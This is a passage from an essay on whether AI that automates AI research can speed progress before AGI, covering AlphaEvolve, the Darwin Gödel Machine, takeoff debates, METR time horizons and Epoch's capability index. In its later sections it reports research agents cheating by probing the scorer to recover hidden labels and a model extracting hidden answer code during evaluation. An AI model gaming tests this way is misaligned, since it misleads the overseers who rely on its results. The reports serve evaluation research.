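The AI Futures Project's milestones help show how much general ability each stage requires. Under Lifland and colleagues' definition, the leading AI company has reached the first milestone, the automated coder, if it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo puts the corresponding speed-up in coding at about twentyfold. The AI could still be worse than people at some parts of the job, as long as it was much more valuable overall.

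With the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, the company no longer needs its human researchers either. Only the last milestone, an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would be AGI by almost any definition. In this sequence, automated research produces full generality.

An automated coder could clearly fall far short of AGI. It is less clear that a superhuman AI researcher could. A research project may take months, and the person running it has to remember what failed, notice when a surprising result comes from a bug, and drop a favourite idea when the evidence contradicts it. An AI as bad as GPT-5 at storing new memories would have trouble running a research programme, though software that keeps good notes for it might help.

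Even Eth and Davidson blur the distinction by calling each worker in their imaginary company an "AGI", although it only has to do software research. A system that can replace any remote researcher at an AI company must read, write, plan, program, do mathematics and judge other people's work. It might still be bad at comforting a patient or reading a map, but there would be fairly few things it couldn't do.

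The argument for specialist AI is therefore strongest when people keep the jobs that AI does badly. A company with automated coders and a few hundred excellent human researchers could move much faster than today without building anything close to AGI. Human judgment would then limit its speed, and removing that limit would take AI with some of the abilities that AGI requires.

### Many tools and no single self

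In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes a form of recursive improvement that doesn't involve a self-improving machine. He argues that AI research already improves itself through thousands of tools, which people choose and combine.

His first example is Theano, a software library that nobody would call intelligent. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for each new family of models, which was slow and led to many mistakes. Theano and its successors derived the formulas automatically, so many more people could design neural networks and many more designs became worth trying.

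AI tools now do similar things for other parts of the work. Some choose the settings for a training run, often with a tenth or less of the computing a simple search would use. Others look for better network designs or write code that uses chips more efficiently. The improved research then produces better tools.

Drexler concludes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". Even coordinating the tools is a task that a tool can do. A large collection of specialised systems might therefore cover all of AI research without any one of them being general. But he gives language models a special place because they can understand a request in context and call on the right tools, so his account still includes a good deal of general ability.

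Bostrom's seed AI reaches a point where it contributes more to its own progress than its programmers do. Drexler expects capabilities to accumulate gradually, because removing one bottleneck leaves researchers waiting on the next, though he adds that removing all of them would mean a revolution. His account supports the idea that recursive improvement can begin before AGI, but it makes a sudden start less likely.

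Gradual automation of the kind Drexler describes could still speed up research abruptly near the end, because the last 10% of research tasks matters so much. If AI does its share instantly, cutting the human share of the work from 50% to 40% raises the speed of research from 2 to 2.5 times its old level. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the speed from 10 to 100 times. Tools could therefore take over research at a steady rate for years with modest results, then produce most of the acceleration as they take over the last few tasks.

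### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

By 2025 AI systems were making useful improvements to AI itself. Google DeepMind announced one such system, AlphaEvolve, that May. A person gives it a starting program and a second program that scores any replacement. Google's Gemini language models then generate changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It includes the best versions as examples in later prompts to Gemini.

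AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%. Because Gemini is part of AlphaEvolve, the system was helping to train the next version of itself.

The loop was very weak, though. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 successive gains of 1%. Google's engineers also picked the problems, wrote the scoring programs and decided which results to use. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2002 prediction that a young seed AI would begin by improving small parts of itself, with programmers supplying clear measures of success.

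The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the same month, comes closer to the traditional picture because it rewrites its own code. It starts as a simple coding agent, meaning a language model and the software that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent analyzes a record of its own failures and edits its code, and the system then gives the new version a programming test. The archive also keeps weaker agents that still work, because later edits to a mediocre agent sometimes produce an excellent one.

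After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agent had given itself better tools for editing files and had begun to write several solutions and choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent kept making all the changes, and that version improved less. So the agents did get better at improving agents, which is the effect the argument depends on. But the language model inside them never changed. The system improved only the software around the model, much as a better harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and at some point such improvements stop helping. People had also set in advance the test and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop further.

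Both systems are good evidence that AI can improve parts of AI when a program can measure success, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a research direction or sustain the gains. Interest in recursive self-improvement has since grown quickly. Many start-ups began to focus on it in 2026, and ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on it.

### The threshold in rules

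Some rules already use AI research ability as a threshold, without waiting for AGI. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level is full automation of AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's framework includes a level for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called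 for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. An international statement by AI scientists, quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, would allow AI systems to improve themselves only with explicit human approval. All such rules have to define self-improvement, and Drexler's account shows how hard that is. A ban on machines that rewrite themselves would miss most of the tools he describes, but a ban on AI that helps build better AI would cover ordinary work at every AI company.

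## The case that generality is the threshold

An AI that specializes in AI research could set off rapid progress only if research ability can be separated from general ability. Some people think it can't, but they disagree about what follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a sudden leap once an AI becomes general enough. Robin Hanson, the AI researcher François Chollet, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both formerly of the research group Epoch AI, think broad ability depends on many skills, accumulated knowledge and a supporting economy. They therefore don't expect runaway progress until AI is good at most things, and perhaps not even then.

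### A core that carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think much of intelligence is a single core of accurate, useful thinking that works on any subject. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI has enough of this core to do well in fields far from its training. He expects such a system to master subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own.

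The argument is that training an AI on video games, proofs or business plans rewards the same habits, such as keeping track of evidence and dropping a plan that isn't working. Soares compares these habits to arithmetic, where the rules someone learns by counting apples also apply to counting anything else. An AI that learned enough of these habits would improve in many fields at once, including some its developers had never thought about.

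Soares is mainly worried about safety. He thinks nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want, so the training that kept a weaker system obedient would fail just as the system became powerful. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the opposite case, that good behaviour carries over further than ability does. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI.

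This leap doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Soares points out that humans became far more capable than every other animal without being able to rewrite their own brains. He accepts that self-improvement is one way an AI could make the leap.

Strictly speaking, a leap of this kind would not happen before AGI, because it would produce AGI. But the last system before the leap might fall well short of most definitions of AGI, and the next one might far exceed them.

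### The comparison with human evolution

Soares's main evidence is that something like this has happened once. Other animals improved gradually over hundreds of millions of years, and then humans beat them all on measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can carry. The human ability to build rockets came from brains that evolved for other purposes.

Soares lists the replies he usually gets but does not argue with them at length. One is that natural selection is a poor designer. It favoured survival and reproduction, so a talent for abstract reasoning could have been easy to add for a long time without spreading. By contrast, AI developers train directly for mathematics and programming, so they would probably pick up such gains as soon as they became available, in smaller steps.

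Another reply is that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and people first flew in 1783, in a balloon. For more than 99.9% of human existence, nobody flew. Human airspeed did eventually rise sharply, but long after the brain that made flight possible had evolved.

Culture seems to be the strongest explanation for this delay. Hanson thinks human brains differ from those of other primates just enough to let people pass on innovations and build on them, and that the rest of the leap came from accumulating those innovations. An AI can't repeat this leap by discovering culture, because it already trains on ours.

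That weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it. A fairly small change in the brain did start a process that chimpanzees never started, so thresholds of this kind can exist. AI systems might have one too, since copies of a program can share what they learn far faster than people can. But the human case suggests that the gains would build up after the threshold was crossed instead of arriving all at once. We also can't tell from a single case how common such thresholds are.

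*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues for a jump within the human range instead. Albert Einstein did not have three times as much brain or schooling as other physicists, yet in 1905 he proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. The essay concludes that near the top of the human range, a small gain in intelligence can enormously increase what someone accomplishes. An AI passing that level might suddenly solve problems that nobody had been able to solve.

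One commenter objected that evolution never tuned people for abstract physics, so Einstein may just have been unusually well tuned for it. Developers already tune AI for abstract reasoning, which leaves less to gain from a lucky adjustment. Another commenter pointed out that anyone even slightly ahead of the rest of the world gets to make the next discoveries. If so, an AI's ability could rise quite smoothly while its discoveries came in a burst.

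### Out-innovating the world

Hanson debated sudden takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008 and returned to the subject in 2014, in reply to Bostrom's argument that a single project's AI could improve itself past everyone else. Hanson takes "intelligence" to mean ability at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. In his view, a system that does well across a wide range of tasks needs thousands of good modules, each handling a particular kind of job, so there is no one place to improve it.

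A small project would therefore have to produce better versions of all those modules, faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson asks what could give it such an advantage, since its rivals can buy most of the same tools and any feedback that speeds up its work should speed up theirs too. Keeping its inventions secret would stop others from building on them, but the project would also lose the income it needs to grow. He compares Bostrom's picture to that of somebody in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith making one in his forge.

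Luke Muehlhauser quotes a later statement in which Hanson describes the scenario he doubts. In it, a small team finds one big improvement in its AI's design, which quickly leads to several related ones. Soon the team and its AI are better at innovation, or at theft, than everyone else combined.

Language models are evidence against part of Hanson's argument. Developers trained one kind of network with one method, and it improved at translation, tax law and programming together, without a separate module for each. This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

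Hanson's point about rivals has held up better, since no company's public models have pulled far ahead of the others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy problems, and the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within five percentage points of one another on a single try.

The difficulty of out-innovating the world also depends on a project's initial share of research capacity. A team with 0.01% of the world's capacity would have to become about 10,000 times as productive as everyone else, per unit of capacity, to match their combined output, while a company with 20% would have to become only four times as productive. Hanson had tiny projects in mind, and a company that trains its models on more than 100,000 GPUs is not tiny. His argument is also compatible with the whole industry speeding up together, since he accepts that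 smarter machines could greatly raise economic growth.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI tests, made a different objection in 2017. He argued that no intelligence is general in the abstract, because every mind is adapted to a particular body and a particular set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. He also argued that most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, tools, books and other people. Civilisation has improved itself over many generations, but no individual brain has designed a better brain. He concluded that a cleverer AI would also be held back by its surroundings.

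*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Teams of five Claude agents worked on training methods to fix faults in small language models, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. On sycophancy, the agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score when they had a survey of earlier research and 21% when they didn't. They closed 23% with a forum for sharing results and 17% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the difference, but the agents do seem to have relied on human knowledge and on one another.

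An AI company can supply these surroundings, which weakens Chollet's argument. A software researcher needs papers, code, chips and colleagues, and the colleagues can be other copies of the same AI. His argument is good when applied to a single brilliant AI working in isolation, but thousands of agents in a data centre, reading everything people have published and everything the other agents have tried, are much closer to a small civilisation.

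### Ordinary jobs first

Erdil and Barnett think people underestimate how many different things a researcher does. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they reviewed a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the tasks, and for only one of the five most important. The others required skills such as handling samples, operating equipment, coordinating with other people or keeping track of a long project.

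Erdil and Barnett argue that an AI that could do all of this could already do most ordinary jobs. Companies would also have more reason to use it for those jobs than for research, because the US economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research and development labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect several disruptive waves of job automation before AI produces explosive progress in science. The public would have warning of that progress, and opinion about AI would change profoundly before it arrived.

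The economists Jones and Tonetti also find gradual change in a model of the whole economy. In it, machines take over more and more tasks, but the tasks that people still do become "weak links" that limit everything else. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

Both arguments are much more convincing for medicine, or for the economy as a whole, than for AI research, since improving a training program doesn't involve handling toxic samples. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett rely mainly on the limited supply of chips for experiments, which isn't an argument about generality. Their stronger point is that AI research still requires long projects, teamwork and competent use of a computer, and an AI that had mastered those would be useful in many office jobs.

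### Easy problems that models still get wrong

If generality is the threshold, the weaknesses AI still has in late 2026 matter a good deal. Kelly's team at Google looked for them with 544 short problems that most people can solve without special knowledge. One problem is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems come in 136 families of four close variants, and the team ran each model on every problem six times.

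Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. For one variant that a model got right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the family's score. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers. Three variants score 1, the other scores 5/15, and the whole family falls to one third. The measure is very strict, so models that look similar on a single try can end up far apart.

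| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the models they used to build the test had got wrong. The results also cannot show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody gave people the repeated version. On a single try at one problem from each family, people working without tools got 90.8% right, which is below the best models. A person who made random mistakes at that rate would get 16 out of 16 only about one time in five.

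Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. People found the visual problems easiest and did worst on mathematics, rules and logic, while the models did the reverse. More reasoning barely improved the models' results on visual problems. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-out-of-16 score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following problems, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

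This weakens the case for a core that carries over everywhere, because a large gain in reasoning barely improved perception. Soares could answer that the core hasn't arrived yet. But the results also weaken the opposing case, because the models are weakest at perceptual tasks like counting mugs, which AI research rarely involves, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following problems.

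Weaknesses within research itself matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where the company's own agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of a trained model. Programming is supposed to be what AI does best, so few people would have guessed that the agents would do worst on the coding tasks. This suggests that forecasters will also have trouble predicting which parts of research AI takes over next.

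### Testing research taste

AI may also lack research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people are still better at this, including at deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company tried to measure the gap.

It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models saw only what had happened up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's step and the human's. That copy chose the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of cases, and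 the step from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%.

These numbers don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The researcher had made a mistake in all 129 moments, and almost any sensible alternative has a fair chance of beating a known mistake. The judge also knew the result of the human's step, while nobody had tried Claude's. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It also checked 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them.

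Putting the two results together gives a rough idea of the gap. If *q* is the share of moments at which a researcher is about to go astray, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall share of wins is

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 50% only when *q* is above 0.68. Claude would come out ahead overall only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time, which they presumably don't.

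The improvement between models is better evidence than the scores themselves. All the models faced the same 129 moments, so how Anthropic chose those moments can't easily explain why the later model won about 17 more of them. Models really did improve in five months, at least on this narrow kind of judgment.

### Agents that ran a research project

Anthropic went further in a project it published in April 2026, in which agents chose their own experiments. The question was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The weak model labels the training data, making mistakes, and the strong model has to learn from those labels. The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

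(score with the method − weak model's score) / (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compare how much of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model could reach with correct answers was recovered by people and by AI agents. Two of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% means 79.4%.

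The agents had an advantage because they could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. So people still had to work out which results to trust.

People had also given each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

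Results on other problems were mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another method worked only on mathematics. The strong model in the project had only 4 billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the idea poorly, since they tried only one way of extracting the model's preferences. Still, the agents had found tricks that suited particular small models, and judging which tricks will work in a large one is a big part of research taste.

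By August the agents seemed to need less direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and compared them with ideas from teams of Claude agents. The agents' best method did better than the human ideas on all seven faults for which people had submitted them. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on.

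The paper acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents mostly adapted well-known methods, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy followed the same published approach. People had also already decided which faults mattered and how to score them. The agents showed that they could search well once people had set the goal, but whether they could have chosen a worthwhile goal themselves remains open.

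### Whether research needs much taste

Anthropic replies that this may matter less than it sounds. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never develops taste, a few people could set the direction while it did nearly everything else. Anthropic also thinks taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

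Wen and colleagues go further and doubt that taste is needed if only results count, since trying enough different ideas might work just as well. The agents in the August project didn't need much variety either, because their scores kept rising while the range of their ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly.

That works when trying an idea takes little time and computing power. Each attempt in the August project took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so a team could try 150 ideas even though most were mediocre. If each attempt took a month and tied up a company's main computers, 150 of them in a row would take more than 12 years. Chen and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed before anyone runs them, which would amount to giving it research taste.

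So the incremental-work argument seems right for a large share of AI research but doubtful for the most expensive decisions. It gives much more support to a speed-up with people still in charge than to one that continues without them.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Soares's prediction is hard to test before it comes true. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he couldn't say in advance which levels. He also admitted that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He could still be right, but a lack of warning signs can't count as evidence for his view.

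A more direct test would be to leave a whole field, such as organic chemistry, out of models' training and measure how quickly each new generation learns it from a textbook. If models suddenly became much better at learning many unfamiliar fields at once, that would support the idea of a general core. If every field kept needing its own data and practice, Hanson's modules would look like the better description.

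Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research, a prediction that is easier to check. If AI were running a leading company's research from start to finish while most office jobs still needed people, that would be strong evidence against their view. Famous proofs by AI don't settle the question, because Erdil and Barnett expected AI to be good at abstract reasoning such as mathematics.

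To test taste, Anthropic could repeat its study with moments picked at random instead of known mistakes, and with human judges who don't know which step came from Claude. In a harder trial, agents would choose the research question as well as the method and work with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic would then count how many of their results it went on to use in its largest training runs.

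## The case that progress stays gradual, and the record so far

People who expect gradual progress doubt that AI would suddenly acquire either generality or skill in AI research, so they don't need to settle which matters more. Their view is easier to test than Soares's, since anyone can compare it with past technologies and with several years of measurements of AI.

### The slightly worse machine

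In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made a well-known argument for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still have a large effect. The first AI able to transform the economy would therefore arrive in an economy that weaker AI had already changed a great deal.

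The argument also applies to recursive self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that improves itself slowly to appear before AI that improves itself quickly. AlphaEvolve fits that expectation, since it shortened the training of its own successor by only 1%.

Christiano defined his "slow takeoff" scenario by economic growth. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require 19% a year. This is slow only compared with the alternative, in which AI has little effect until one decisive system appears.

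Yudkowsky accepts that every system has precursors but denies that a nearly finished system must have nearly the same effects as the finished one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction, the almost complete pile of uranium and graphite produced hardly any power. He also cites AlphaGo, which contained few new ideas by the standards of the field but broke the trend in computer Go.

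The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI that is nearly good enough is nearly as useful as one that is good enough. A coding assistant that makes mistakes can save a programmer time long before it can work alone, which supports Christiano's view. An AI running a research project unattended is different, because one serious mistake in the third week may spoil the whole project.

The economic test could mistake steady progress in AI for a sudden jump. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still have no visible effect on world output until very late. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units a year and doesn't grow, while AI's output grows tenfold every year. When AI produces 12.5 units, total output is 112.5, only about 12.5% more than four years earlier. A year later AI produces 125 units and the total is 225. Total output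 has doubled in one year without first doubling in four, although AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to take decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish three stages that each take time: inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

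The need for real-world testing is another limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, people need evidence from one use of a system before they can safely extend it to the next. Laboratory tests are a poor substitute for that evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

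Some evidence from late 2026 supports the distinction between test scores and useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

These limits are weakest inside AI companies. A company that develops a better coding agent can give it to its own engineers the same day, without getting a regulator's approval or retraining hospital staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore good evidence that hospitals and factories will change slowly, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve AI.

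Slow adoption also makes Christiano's early warning less likely. Yudkowsky noted that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that procedure takes up most of the remaining time. He expected the economy to stay roughly on its old path until AI was powerful enough to get around such obstacles. If he is right, we can learn little about what AI can do from steady economic statistics.

### How often technologies jump

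*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, tries to replace such arguments with a historical base rate. The group looked for discontinuities in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for instance, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years of progress.

The group concluded that jumps of more than about ten years of progress are rare on measures people care about. It had verified around five at the time. A 2020 update covered 37 trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Because the group was looking for jumps, they are probably more common in its sample than among ordinary technologies.

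AI Impacts also reviewed reasons to think AI would be an exception and found none convincing. One was that a company could run a huge number of copies of a powerful system as soon as it had trained it. The group replied that this is true of most software, and that the copies would usually replace a slightly worse program already running everywhere.

The base rate is useful, but measuring jumps in years of progress makes large jumps in AI look small. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, ten years of progress means 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. For a ten-year jump overnight, an AI that could do one-hour tasks on Monday would have to do 100,000-year tasks on Tuesday. A hundredfold jump overnight would count as only a little over two years of progress, but would still be an enormous shock.

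### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The evaluation organisation METR developed the measure used in this example. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes, METR paid them extra for speed or success and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded which ones each model completed.

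For each model, METR fits a curve to the results, as it explains in *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve relates the chance of success *P* to the human time *t*, and one way to write it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 14 hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 14 hours. Many people misread it as the length of time the model works.

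The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the work has to be. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 14 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. These imply a *b* of about 0.53. On the same curve, the model would have a 26% chance of completing a 100-hour task but would reach 90% reliability only on tasks shorter than about 13 minutes.

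The time horizons of AI models have grown very fast. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that took people two seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, could do tasks that took them nearly two hours. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Doubling every four months would be 8-fold growth a year.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
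|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from METR's January 2026 revision, as reported in *METR Time Horizons*. The latest estimate comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a working week.

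These figures mostly support Christiano's view. The horizon grew from seconds to days over seven years without any obvious discontinuity, and at almost every stage the best model was a moderately better version of one that people were already using.

Even if progress was gradual, it was not predictable. Someone who trusted the trend at the end of 2023, with the time horizon doubling every seven months, would have expected it to grow about elevenfold over the next two years. If it doubled every 3.5 months instead, it would grow more than a hundredfold. The forecast would end up two years behind, even though no single model would have surprised anyone very much.

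*METR Time Horizons* argued that the faster pace would not last. Developers had recently begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, but once it used a large share of their computing, they would no longer be able to multiply that spending so easily. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month trend in 2027. The November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

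### When the tasks ran out

The measurements became much less reliable as models improved. Most of the tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but *METR's Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even the new set contained few tasks the latest models could not do. By the following month, the best models could do almost everything in it, according to *METR's February 2026 progress report* (2026).

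METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set. METR's David Rein stressed that people should take its warnings about "extremely noisy" measurements literally, according to Understanding AI. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings, which would take more than a year at four months per doubling.

Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating attempts as successes or failures.

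For much of 2026, the best-known measure of AI progress could not have distinguished a jump from ordinary growth, because its tasks were too short. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was around 40 hours in April, but the longest task in the set took 30 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

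The ceiling affects the 80% horizon less, because that horizon depends more on shorter tasks. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability but on or slightly below it at 80%. That suggests some of the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was noise.

### One score from many tests

Epoch AI avoids part of the ceiling problem by combining many benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index used 37 of them when Todd described it in spring 2026. In outline, each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and each model has a capability *C*. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results, using a formula of this kind:

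expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. When several models score close to 100% on an easy test, harder tests can still separate them. Two models can also be compared without taking all the same tests, as long as other models' results link the tests they took. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130.

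Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind the leader and GPT-5.6 Sol was four behind. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Epoch thinks progress on the index sped up in early 2024, about when METR's time horizons began to grow faster. The two measures use different tests, so the speedup is probably real.

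There is little sign of a further acceleration. Outside analysts put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the index, which may be slightly too high. On that estimate, the index rose 31 points in the 22 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, or 1.4 points a month. It rose another five points in the five months from Mythos Preview to Astra, or one point a month. Two intervals are far too few to show a slowdown, but they don't suggest explosive growth.

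However, an average can hide differences between skills. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Todd found that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in only two months. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more programming and more tasks in which the model works as an agent.

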